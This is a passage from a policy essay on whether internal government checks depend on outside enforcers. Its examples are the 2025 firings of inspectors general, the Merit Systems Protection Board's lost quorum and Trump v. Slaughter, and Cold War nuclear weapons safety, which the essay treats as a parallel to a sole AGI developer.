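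The CIA review is the most useful of the five for testing the dependence thesis, because the Bush administration kept it from the public. The agency's inspector general reported in 2004 that interrogators had gone beyond even the permissive guidance of the Office of Legal Counsel and had waterboarded one detainee 183 times. A redacted version came out only after Barack Obama took office. Even so, the review reportedly contributed to the office's decision to withdraw its support for coercive interrogation, which counts against the claim that internal checks get all their force from outside.

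The effect did not last. Under new leadership, the office again approved harsh interrogations at the CIA's request. In 2007 the CIA also opened an investigation of its inspector's office, which led to a new "quality control" officer and an ombudsman to hear complaints against the inspector. Secrecy made both steps easier, though public exposure might not have prevented either one.

None of the five reviews led to consequences for senior officials. Sinnar's explanation is that inspectors avoided constitutional questions, rarely recommended discipline for an agency's leaders, and made their recommendations to agencies and politicians who had little to gain by helping immigrants, foreigners or Muslims. She did not want to give inspectors the power to enforce their findings, because she thought that lacking it helped leave them free to criticize. Even with Congress behind them, inspectors in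 these cases stopped particular abuses more often than they reduced the powers that had made the abuses possible, though five contrasting cases cannot show how often inspectors succeed in general.

### Two sentences and a lawsuit

Late on Friday, January 24, 2025, in the first week of Trump's second term, inspectors general received emails dismissing them immediately "due to changing priorities." The agencies cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. Trump had not given Congress notice or reasons. Pasternak notes in *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that Presidents Obama and Biden each removed one inspector general, in both cases for an alleged cause.

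Eight of the seventeen, including the inspectors for the Departments of Defense, State and Veterans Affairs, sued in *Storch v. Hegseth*. Judge Ana Reyes refused an emergency order in February 2025, heard full arguments in March, and ruled on September 24. By then the Senate had confirmed a new inspector for Veterans Affairs, although the plaintiffs had asked the judge to hurry because of that nomination.

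Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate anyone. A plaintiff who wants a court to order reinstatement must show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or another ordinary remedy cannot repair. She reasoned that the inspectors had lost only thirty days in office, because the president could have removed them lawfully by giving notice and reasons, and could still do so if she reinstated them. She treated the missing notice as a breach of statute rather than the kind of extraordinary situation that would justify an injunction (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025).

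Judge Gesell had not reinstated Archibald Cox either, but outside pressure had already restored Cox's office. The inspectors had no such pressure behind them in 2025. In the override condition, p was as high as it could be, since the dismissals were public within hours, but the legal part of S was tiny. At most, the law could impose a month's delay, a letter to Congress and perhaps some back pay. A month after the ruling, Trump dismissed the inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, again without proper notice or any stated reason.

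Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which struck down removal protections at the Federal Trade Commission in mid-2026. She restarted the case on July 20, 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. She told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial, and to schedule a conference for the week of August 24. The inspectors can still seek remedies such as back pay, but eighteen months after the emails they had not won any relief.

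### The case for a president's own watchdogs

Government lawyers argued that Congress cannot place any limit on the president's power to remove these officials, because the Constitution makes him responsible for the executive branch. Florida and Tennessee filed briefs supporting the government, as did Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department. The White House called the dismissed inspectors "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" but gave no reasons for any individual dismissal.

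The dismissals can also be defended without relying on constitutional doctrine. Voters elect the president but not inspectors general. A president who inherits inspectors he distrusts will probably ignore their advice, and he may learn more from people he has chosen. Ronald Reagan set a precedent when he dismissed all the sitting inspectors general on taking office in 1981 and later reappointed some of them. Even Judge Reyes called the president's authority to remove inspectors "undisputed".

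This is a reasonable defence of removing inspectors, but it doesn't explain why Trump skipped the notice, which would have been easy to give. It also ignores the inspectors' duty to inform Congress. Under the Act, presidents must choose inspectors without regard to party because Congress relies on them for information, so a president who picks them for loyalty is choosing Congress's source as well as his own auditor. He could reasonably pick people he trusts if their only job were to help him manage his departments, but he shouldn't be the only one choosing the people who tell Congress what his administration is doing. The Act requires the Senate to confirm his choices, a compromise that works only if the Senate is willing to reject some of them.

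### What Congress defended

The Senate confirmed eight of Trump's nominees for inspector general in about a year. Pasternak, citing a count by *Government Executive*, reports that six of them had held political or policy jobs in one of Trump's administrations. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they would oversee. One was Cheryl Mason, the new inspector general for Veterans Affairs, who had been a senior adviser to its secretary. Another, T. March Bell of Health and Human Services, said at his confirmation hearing that he would "support the initiatives" of the president and his health secretary.

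*Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, published in Executive Functions, a newsletter Jack Goldsmith co-writes, holds Congress largely responsible for this. It singles out Senator Charles Grassley, for years the inspectors' leading defender, for doing relatively little. Members of Congress objected at first. Grassley and Senator Richard Durbin sent a letter about the dismissals, and a group of senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors' lawsuit, but the Senate kept confirming the replacements.

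Congress did more to protect the inspectors' shared council, which trains them, reviews their work and runs the website where they publish reports. In autumn 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's money. The council furloughed 25 people, and its website went offline, along with more than two dozen inspectors' sites that took whistleblower complaints. The Washington Post's *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence* (2026) reported that the budget office later agreed, at Congress's request, to continue the funding. After months of dispute with that office, the council's chair no longer wanted the job. The other inspectors elected Mason to replace her and, according to the *Post*, hoped she would improve the council's standing with the administration.

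Surprisingly, the administration followed the 2022 law's rules for choosing acting inspectors general. Most of the Senate-confirmed posts were still empty in 2026, and *Executive Functions* found that whenever Trump passed over a first assistant, he chose someone the law allowed and sent Congress his reasons. In his letters, he said he was doing this as a courtesy and not because Congress could limit his power. Because he followed these rules, career officials were running most of the offices. The administration therefore broke one rule in the Act and obeyed another, although no court order enforced either. The most likely explanation is that the second rule constrained the president little, because he could still choose among many career employees and remove an acting inspector who annoyed him.

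Trump removed some inspectors general after the January dismissals. In February 2025, the inspector at the US Agency for International Development lost his job the day after warning that staff cuts had weakened controls over $8.2 billion in undistributed aid. On May 23, René Rocque, the acting inspector at the Education Department, wrote to House committees that the department was denying her office documents and interviews. Trump replaced her less than two weeks later. In November he dismissed Joe Allen, the acting inspector at the federal housing finance regulator, who was preparing to tell Congress that his agency was not cooperating. The timing does not prove retaliation, but an inspector who noticed it would hesitate to write to Congress.

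### Fewer reports, and fewer about the top

The inspectors' output fell. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reports that in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year, inspectors in cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than their average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, also found a decline in both. The Partnership revised its analysis in August 2026 because shutdowns had delayed some of the reports it was counting, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

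Staff losses probably explain part of the fall. Pasternak calculates from federal personnel data that inspectors' offices lost about 12% of their staff between 2024 and 2026, and the main Treasury office lost over 30%. Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found that Trump requested 28% less than in 2024 for the inspectors at Justice and Interior, but only 2% less at Health and Human Services and 6% less at Defense, where his own appointees had recently taken over. Two departments are too few to show that he favoured his appointees.

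The subjects of inspectors' reports show more about whether inspectors restrain leaders than the number of reports does, because most of their work is routine auditing that rarely threatens anybody powerful. CBPP (2025), from a research group critical of the administration, found that few inspectors published investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months. Investigations often take longer than that, so the finding is weak evidence by itself, but specific cases point the same way. The Justice Department's inspector general's office declined to investigate claims that the FBI had fired people for political reasons, partly because of "limited resources". The new Defense inspector, Platte Moring, froze a staff proposal to evaluate the targeting of boats suspected of smuggling drugs. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first and worried that the review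 could become political.

Moring's predecessor, Steven Stebbins, had the same legal powers but less formal standing, as a career official holding the post temporarily. Unlike Moring, he confronted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, completing a highly critical report on Hegseth's part in "Signalgate", in which senior officials discussed military plans on a commercial messaging app. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had jointly requested that investigation. *Executive Functions* suggests that their request helps to explain why Hegseth let Stebbins finish, and it found no similar pressure on Moring over the boats.

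Two other cases fit the dependence thesis less well. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman whom Trump made inspector general of the Labor Department, investigated allegations of travel fraud and other misconduct by Trump's own labor secretary, and two of her senior aides resigned. Joseph Cuffari, a first-term Trump appointee who kept his job at Homeland Security, investigated a $220 million advertising campaign under Secretary Kristi Noem, whom Trump later fired in connection with it. *Executive Functions* suggests that the White House wanted Noem out anyway but has no good explanation for the Labor case. Both men were investigating the president's subordinates, and a president can benefit from inspectors who catch misconduct by a secretary. These cases are therefore compatible with inspectors having become much less willing to examine the president's own policies.

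### An office that could only advise

The Department of Homeland Security's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, another internal check, had much less protection than an inspector general. Congress provided for the office in the 2002 law that created the department. The office investigated complaints and advised the department's leaders but could not overrule them, and its annual report went to Congress through the department.

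Margo Schlanger, a law professor who once ran the office, used the term "Offices of Goodness" (2014) for offices that Congress places inside an agency to promote a value its members care about but the agency does not regard as central. Their staff advise the people who run operations but have no authority over them. Schlanger warned that such an office becomes cosmetic unless somebody deliberately maintains both its influence and its commitment. The two can conflict, because an adviser who objects to everything stops getting invited to meetings, while one who wants to stay welcome may stop objecting. Sinnar's study of internal rights offices, including this one, *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), described a constant risk of "mission drift", in which the staff turn from protecting rights to protecting national security.

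In March 2025 the department moved to eliminate the office and told nearly all of its staff that their jobs would end. A spokeswoman said the office and two other internal oversight offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. Advocacy groups sued because Congress had required the office by law. The department then said it would keep carrying out the office's statutory duties, but it did so with only a small fraction of the former staff. The lawsuit may have kept the office in existence legally, but it did not bring back most of the people who had investigated complaints, and the office could do little without them.

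Leaders of the Department of Homeland Security also obstructed their inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, but he kept working. By March 2026 they had revoked or denied his staff's access to at least eight databases, and their general counsel had suggested that the secretary, Kristi Noem, could shut down his investigations. Cuffari wrote to the congressional oversight committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his work. When Noem next testified, members of both parties questioned her about it.

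## The civil-service tribunal that lost its quorum

The dismissed inspectors general could take their case straight to a federal judge, but most civil servants cannot. Under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, an employee with a grievance about her job usually has to take it first to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a three-member tribunal inside the executive branch. The board is therefore both an internal check and career staff's usual route to the courts. It had no quorum for most of 2025, after President Trump removed members.

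### From dismissal to the courthouse

Suppose an agency wants to fire a career analyst who has finished her probationary period. It must normally give her written notice, reasons and a chance to reply. If it fires her anyway, she can appeal to the board, where an administrative judge (a board employee, not a member of the federal judiciary) takes evidence and decides the case. Either side can then ask the board's members to review that decision. She can appeal a final decision to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which mostly reviews the record the board compiled.

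Some complaints go first to the Office of Special Counsel, which is unrelated to special prosecutors like Archibald Cox. The office investigates retaliation against whistleblowers and other abuses of personnel powers, and it can ask the board to reverse an agency's action. Employees in their first year or two on the job have few appeal rights of their own, so they depend heavily on the office's willingness to take up their cases.

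The Supreme Court has ruled out most alternatives to this route. In *Elgin v. Department of Treasury* (2012), it held that employees covered by the Act must "proceed exclusively through the statutory review scheme" when they appeal actions the Act covers. A district judge must dismiss a complaint about one of these actions, even if the employee alleges that the government violated her constitutional rights.

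A specialist tribunal is cheaper than a lawsuit, and sending appeals to one court keeps the law consistent. Congress also allowed presidents to remove the board's members and the Special Counsel only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so that these officials could not be fired for siding with employees. But a president who disables the board obstructs both the internal hearing and the court case that is supposed to follow it.

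### An empty bench

In February 2025, Trump dismissed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and the board's chair, Cathy Harris. He accused neither of anything the statute listed as grounds for removal. Both sued, and district judges reinstated both. An appeals court then let Dellinger's removal take effect while it considered his case, and he dropped his suit. Harris's case lasted longer, but that spring the Supreme Court suspended the order that had reinstated her.

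The board needs two members to decide cases. Trump had removed Harris and one other member, leaving it without a quorum, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Moves to Replace MSPB in Probationary Worker Termination Appeals*. The board regained its quorum only in October, after the Senate confirmed a new member.

The board's administrative judges went on hearing appeals in the meantime, including thousands of new ones that came in because the administration was cutting the federal workforce. The missing quorum mostly hurt employees who won before these judges. An employee who lost could let the decision become final and go on to the Federal Circuit, but if she won and her agency asked the members for review, her case stopped because there were too few members to review it. The Act gives winners some interim relief, usually including pay, though an agency can keep an employee out of the workplace if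 it decides her return would be too disruptive.

The board had also gone without a quorum for a longer period, from January 2017 to March 2022. That happened because members' terms ended and the Senate did not confirm replacements, not because a president fired anyone. About 3,800 cases were waiting when the Senate finally confirmed new members, so an employee whose agency had asked for review early in 2017 could have waited more than five years for a decision. The new members had cleared nearly all of the backlog by October 2024, according to MeriTalk.

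The earlier gap supports the mildest version of the dependence thesis, that outside bodies create internal checks. It also suggests that outside bodies have to keep re-creating those checks, because a tribunal whose members need Senate confirmation can stop working simply because senators are busy or uninterested. The recovery after 2022 shows that the damage can be repaired, at least when the new members want to do so.

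The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs personnel policy for the president, later proposed that one of its own offices, instead of the board, decide appeals from probationary employees. OPM argued that its office would not be restricted by the lack of a quorum, as the board was, and pointed to the Senate's record of slow confirmations. The office would usually decide on the written record, without extensive discovery (the exchange of evidence between the two sides), and employees would have no right to a hearing.

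OPM has a point about the delays, since a five-year wait is a serious failure. But the president himself caused the 2025 gap in the quorum, and his administration cited it as a reason to move appeals to an office under his control, even though the board had regained its quorum by then.

### Whether employees must still use a broken route

In June 2025, while the board still lacked a quorum, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit asked whether employees still had to use it. The case began as a challenge to a speech rule for immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department. Since 2021, the rule had required them to get a supervisor's approval before giving public speeches about their official duties. Their association sued in a district court in Virginia, claiming that the rule violated the First and Fifth Amendments. The association accepted that the Act sends most workplace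 complaints to the board and argued only that its own claims were of a different kind. The district judge disagreed and dismissed the case.

The Fourth Circuit also thought claims of this kind belonged before the board, but it set aside the dismissal. Earlier decisions had rested on what Congress intended when it kept these disputes out of district court. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that Congress had designed the scheme around an independent board and an independent Special Counsel. Trump had since removed the Special Counsel and two board members, and the government was questioning whether their removal protections were constitutional. If the scheme no longer worked as Congress intended, the court reasoned, Congress might not have wanted to confine employees to it. The court sent the case back for the district judge to find out how well the board was functioning, without ruling that the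 scheme had failed or that employees could now sue in district court.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on May 26, 2026, in an unsigned opinion and without hearing oral argument. It ruled in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026) on the narrow ground that the Fourth Circuit had decided a point neither side had raised. American courts are supposed to decide the dispute that the parties bring them. The association had argued that the Act did not channel its own claims to the board, but the Fourth Circuit took up the much broader idea that the Act might no longer channel anyone's claims, without giving either side a chance to respond. The justices did not decide whether an employee may go to district court when the board cannot function. They also turned down the association's own petition the same day (*Order List*, 2026).

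Only Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, addressed the larger question. He wrote that the Fourth Circuit was also wrong on the merits, because a president's dismissals cannot change what a statute means. "Statutes change only when Congress changes them", he said, and judges may not rewrite a scheme because they think it no longer serves its purpose. On this view, employees would have to use the board however badly it was working. The other seven justices did not join the concurrence, so it doesn't bind lower courts, although some judges will probably find it persuasive.

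Thomas's argument is strong when the complaint is that the board has lost its independence. A judge would struggle to measure how independent a tribunal has to be, and it would be odd if employees could gain or lose the right to sue in district court with each new appointment. The argument is less convincing when the board cannot decide cases at all. Congress gave employees a right to judicial review at the end of the process, and they are denied that right if the board cannot finish the process.

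In the Watergate and surveillance disputes, outside enforcers could act whether or not the internal check had survived. Congress and the press, for example, could respond to Cox's dismissal without going through his office. A civil servant's complaint, by contrast, has to go through the board before it reaches a court, so disabling the board can weaken the outside enforcer too. In the override condition, this lowers p, the chance that an outsider acts, for every complaint that gets stuck. Delay also lowers S, the penalty, because an order to reinstate an employee five years later is unlikely to trouble the leader who fired her, who may have left office by then.

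### Courts that decline to protect the protectors

The board members' legal protection from removal was supposed to prevent this, but it works only if courts enforce it. Judge Reyes had declined to reinstate the inspectors general even though Trump had broken the law. The Supreme Court went further in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, one of the commission's two remaining Democrats, in March 2025. By statute he could remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but he alleged none of these and told her instead that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. A district judge ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision that had upheld the same provision for the same agency. The appeals court refused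 to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case. Slaughter therefore could not enforce her statutory protection against removal during the months before the Court ruled, although the statute had not changed.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. *Trump v. Slaughter* held that the FTC's removal protection violated the separation of powers, and it overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president, who needs subordinates to do the work and can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also noted that when Congress created the first departments in 1789, it treated the power to remove their heads as already belonging to the president. Finally, he argued that voters need to know whom to blame.

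In a passage that bears directly on the dependence thesis, Roberts also argued that officials protected from the president remain subject to politics, because they tend to become more subservient to Congress. If he is right, the independence of such agencies depended largely on which outsider backed them. Roberts saw this as a reason to end the protection, but a defender of internal checks could accept the same observation and argue that the design was meant to work that way.

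Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the historical record is much more mixed than the majority claimed. She argued that for more than ninety years Congress had relied on the Court's approval when it gave agencies power on condition that they keep some distance from the president. She agreed that accountability matters, but thought that continuity and impartiality matter too. The president already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could dismiss commissioners who neglected their duties. She also warned that the rest of an agency's design depends on removal protection. Without it, a president can fire every member from the other party, defeating a rule that both parties be represented, and can reduce a commission to a single member. Something similar had already happened to the Merit Systems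 Protection Board.

Even in its best years, the protection did little for the person it covered. Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey from the FTC in 1933 and got the vacancy he wanted. The Supreme Court ruled against him two years later, but Humphrey had died by then and the suit was over his back pay. The ruling mattered because later presidents and Congresses treated such protections as binding for decades. That deterrent disappears once presidents expect the Court to side with them.

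The government argued, as a fallback, that courts cannot reinstate a dismissed official even if the dismissal was illegal. The majority did not need to decide this, but Sotomayor rejected it, citing a 1959 case in which the Court had approved an injunction returning an official to his job. If a later Court accepts the argument, a president who is legally forbidden to fire an official could still remove her in practice by paying her salary.

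### What remains of the route

The majority said it was not deciding the fate of officials who were not before it. It left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case that day. The *Slaughter* majority did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under the heads of agencies, or ordinary civil servants. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that civil-service tenure rests largely on nineteenth-century decisions about inferior officers, which the new ruling may have called into question. Sotomayor noted that the government had not denied that its argument extended to inferior officers, and perhaps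 to career staff.

She also asked how the ruling would apply to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly judges cases and might therefore resemble a court more than a regulator. A partial answer came a day later, when the justices declined to review a D.C. Circuit decision that had upheld the firing of a former board member, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported. The refusal set no precedent, but it left the lower court's ruling standing. Even with the quorum restored, employees who challenge the administration now have to take their cases first to people the president can probably dismiss at will.

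The Congressional Research Service lists quorum requirements among the options for Congress. If an agency cannot act without a certain number of members, the Senate can limit a president's control of it by refusing to confirm his nominees. This could work for an agency like the FTC, which a president might want to use against businesses he dislikes. It would be counterproductive for the Merit Systems Protection Board, because the board's job is to restrain the executive and paralysing it helps the president.

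A president can also reduce the number of employees who have a right to use the board. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, explained in a separate opinion that civil-service protections do not apply to certain confidential or policy-making positions, and that presidents can gain control by classifying more jobs that way. A 2026 rule did this for "tens of thousands" more positions. Like Katyal, Gorsuch also thought that the president's veto makes it very hard for Congress to take back powers it has delegated.

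At least some dismissed employees can still get a serious hearing from judges whom the president cannot remove. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to dismissals that the administration had based on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution (Wagner 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). Federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three and reserve the full bench for their most important cases.

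Others have stopped waiting for the board. The Justice Department fired its pardon attorney, Liz Oyer, in 2025 over her refusal to recommend restoring the actor Mel Gibson's right to own a gun, according to Wagner (2026), in *Former pardon atty calls MSPB ‘a dead end,’ sues for reinstatement*. In September 2026 she sued to get her job back, arguing that the department broke its own policies when it removed her. Similar reasoning persuaded Judge Gesell in the Cox case. *Margolin* does not settle whether employees can bypass a board that no longer works. A court can rule on that question without repeating the Fourth Circuit's mistake if a plaintiff raises it herself and the government has a chance to answer.

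## The US nuclear weapons complex, which regulated itself in secret

Officials in the earlier cases could turn to outside enforcers, even if those enforcers sometimes did little. From 1946 until the 1980s, the engineers and health staff who worked on American nuclear weapons mostly had no such option. In each period, a single federal agency developed and built the weapons, wrote its own safety rules and checked its own compliance. Secrecy laws stopped its staff from telling reporters, judges or most members of Congress what they knew. This makes the weapons complex one of the closest historical parallels to a sole AGI developer, though it differed in some important ways.

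### One agency and one committee

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the nuclear weapons programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the plants and laboratories and hired companies and universities to run them. The programme passed to the Energy Research and Development Administration in 1975 and to the Department of Energy in 1977, but it continued to regulate itself. *Back to the Future at DOE*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the AEC as one of the most insular agencies in US history.

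The law treated most information about weapon design as "restricted data", and people who disclosed it could go to prison. Newspapers could report a bomber crash that villagers had seen, but they had little chance of finding out whether the bombs' wiring was safe.

Congress handled nearly all of this through one Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which both promoted and oversaw nuclear work. A subcommittee heard testimony on weapons in closed session in April 1973, and the AEC then decided which passages to cut as classified before publication, according to a note in the committee's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973). Even legislators with access lacked basic facts. At another hearing, which Congress published with the stockpile totals deleted, Senator Stuart Symington said nobody had told him and his colleagues how many existing weapons the government would retire.

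The committee could still be useful when its members inspected sites themselves. In 1960 some of them toured NATO bases and were alarmed by how few Americans guarded the nuclear weapons there. Their complaints helped persuade President Kennedy to order electronic locks for those weapons in 1962. A few legislators with security clearances can evidently give internal checks some support without publicity, but a shortage of guards was much easier for them to notice than faulty wiring inside a sealed bomb.

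### The Fowler letter

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One went through most of its normal arming sequence on the way down, and a single switch in the "safe" position prevented it from exploding, according to reports published by the National Security Archive (2022), a private research group. Two later crashes, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattered plutonium. In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, required that a warhead in an accident have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation.

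Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, found that older designs could not guarantee this. A fire can char the plastic in a circuit board until it conducts electricity, or melt solder so that current bypasses a safety switch. By 1972 Sandia's engineers had worked out how to seal off the parts needed for detonation from stray electricity and let power in only through two switches called strong links. One closes when the operator sends a coded signal, and the other when the weapon goes through the motion of a real flight. The engineers also added a weak link, a part the weapon needs in order to fire, which fails at a lower temperature than the strong links.

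The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) gives the arithmetic. Tests suggested that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. Multiplying the rates for two links (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) means both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million, which meets Walske's standard. This multiplication is valid only if the links fail independently.

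On November 15, 1974, Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, wrote to Major General Ernest Graves, the AEC official responsible for weapons, to report shortcomings in the whole stockpile of aircraft-delivered weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter. Fowler explained that designers had expected most of these weapons to spend their lives in storage bunkers, apart from brief journeys, but the military had kept many of them on alert since the early 1960s. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types and replacing several others over the next decade. The letter was secret, and Sandia sent out twelve numbered copies, plus a second set mostly for its own managers.

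The Pentagon and the AEC responded with "mostly delaying actions", according to a history by William Stevens, a longtime Sandia safety official, which the National Security Archive obtained and summarised. Sandia's staff burned and crushed weapon components, mounted them on a board and took it to briefings. Donald Cotter, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the weapons agency, was angry because he saw the display as a challenge to how he and his colleagues managed the stockpile. Sandia kept giving the briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen it.

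Some officials accepted the point in private. A paper from April 1975, apparently written in the Defense Department and reprinted with Fowler's letter, conceded that some weapons did not meet current safety standards. It raised the effect that an accidental nuclear explosion would have on the alert force, and warned that failing to fix the problems could lead to "constraints being imposed on our nuclear forces." Possible action by outside enforcers was therefore part of the case for fixing the weapons. But secrecy made those enforcers unlikely to act on a warning, so the threat they posed depended mostly on an accident too large to hide.

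Bombs with the new system began entering the stockpile in 1977, but the departments did not start modifying existing weapons until 1984. In 1985, a presidential task group called that delay distressing. In 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had the new system.

The short-range attack missile, or SRAM, caused the most concern because the Air Force kept it on bombers that waited on runways and ran their engines in drills. A fuel fire there could have spread plutonium or possibly set off a nuclear explosion. In September 1980, a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The Air Force kept the missile on alert for almost ten more years.

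### What the engineers achieved by themselves

Internal checks did have some effect in those years. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, required the new safety system in every new design. He and Stevens refused to sign releases for new weapons that lacked it. Neither Congress nor the press was demanding this. Most of the improvement in the stockpile before 1984 came from new weapons replacing old ones.

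The National Security Archive's summary of Stevens's history includes other successes. A safety review of the Navy's Polaris A-3 missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with its circuits and launch it without authority. The Navy proposed changes, but an AEC official, Richard Shay, thought they were not enough. Walske agreed, and the Navy had to make alterations costing millions of dollars. Shay got a pay rise. Stevens also formally dissented from the deployment plan for the Army's Pershing II missile because he thought it could allow an unauthorised launch. An Army captain who had worked at Sandia then found a solution, a safety device in the first stage that needed a coded signal.

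Insiders also sometimes opposed cost savings on safety grounds. In the mid-1970s a Defense Department study proposed loading more plutonium-bearing weapons onto each transport aircraft, which it estimated would save about $18 million a year. Scientists from the weapons laboratories objected that this would make a crash worse, and the proposal stalled. The weapons agency's own risk study then helped persuade it to stop flying such weapons. Weapons scientists also reported problems that might have made their own laboratories look bad. In 1975 officials from two laboratories told Washington that "there may be a problem" with the chance that one accidental detonation would set off other weapons stored nearby.

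These cases count against the strongest version of the claim that internal checks depend on outside ones, since the insiders got results that no outsider had demanded. It probably helped that Sandia designed the weapons, because the military could not get a new one without Sandia's engineers. It probably also helped that two departments shared responsibility for safety, so an engineer who lost an argument in one might find an ally in the other.

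Polaris is weaker evidence that internal checks can restrain leaders than it first appears. The Navy resisted, but Walske worked for the secretary of defense, so a senior official was using an internal check on a subordinate service. An inspector general who investigates a cabinet secretary on behalf of a president is in much the same position. In the dispute over old bombs, by contrast, the senior officials themselves did not want to act.

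The engineers also had much less leverage over weapons already in service. The military did not need Sandia's signature to keep an old bomb, and refitting one took money from new weapons, which had priority in the stockpile programme. In the override condition, G was therefore larger and R smaller for old weapons. Sandia's managers were also reluctant to recommend refits, partly because doing so would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect.

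The shared responsibility for safety weakened over time. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. That year Cotter, cutting staff to save money, reduced the number of nuclear safety officers in his office from three to one and lowered the rank of the post. Relations between the two departments over safety then got worse. The loss of the committee may have contributed, but the programme had also just become part of a much larger department with many other concerns, so the timing is only weak evidence that it did.

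### Congress in 1989 and 1990

In 1988 a review for the Energy Department, chaired by Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer, found that "attention to safety has waned." Moe briefed military and civilian officials, but little happened. In 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia and spent half an hour with Peurifoy. Glenn raised the problem with the energy secretary, James Watkins, who had not known of Peurifoy's concerns. The directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress. In the spring of 1990 *The Washington Post* published articles on the risks, and Peurifoy was a key source.

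At a Senate hearing in May 1990, Energy Department officials acknowledged problems with several warheads but insisted that all the weapons were now safe. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) that the laboratory directors' testimony undercut this claim. On June 8 the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, took the SRAM off alert bombers, and by the end of the year he had made the ban permanent. About a year of outside attention brought this about, after fifteen years of internal warnings had failed to.

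The outsiders would have known very little without Sandia's engineers, who by then had test results, studies and a well-rehearsed briefing. This illustrates Metzger's point that internal and external checks reinforce each other, although secrecy kept them apart for most of the period. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), a campaign group, removing the weapons Peurifoy thought unsafe took twelve years, briefings to more than 5,000 people, two high-level reviews and one journalist's exposé. Peurifoy had mostly worked within the system and its secrecy rules, and he later regretted not having been braver.

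In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee also appointed three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review nuclear weapons safety as a whole. The Drell panel reported in December and recommended putting the electrical safety system in every weapon. It also wanted all bombs and missiles carried by aircraft to use an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, which only a quarter of the stockpile used. It saw no technical reason for delay.

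The panel also found conflicts of interest in how officials had set up the internal checks. The branch of the military that would use a weapon chaired the two committees that reviewed its safety, and most committee members reported to that branch. The law required a serving officer of flag rank to chair a newer committee. The chair at the time was a one-star admiral, and some of the committee's members outranked him. The Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant, or filled only by acting officials, for more than three years.

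The panel proposed "red teams" to look for faults in each weapon. These teams would include no one from the weapon's design team, and they could take a dispute to both cabinet secretaries if it could not be settled lower down. The panel also said that those who claimed a system was safe should have to prove it. Congress's experts responded to the failure largely by asking for better internal checks.

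Outside attention did not always lead to the safer choice. In 1983 officials had chosen a more easily detonated explosive for the W88 warhead on the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. The safer explosive has about two-thirds as much energy for its weight, and using it would have meant giving up roughly a tenth of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some explosive power. The panel called for an urgent review of whether to redesign the missile, but the Navy kept the existing design, and the explosive in the W88 was not replaced.

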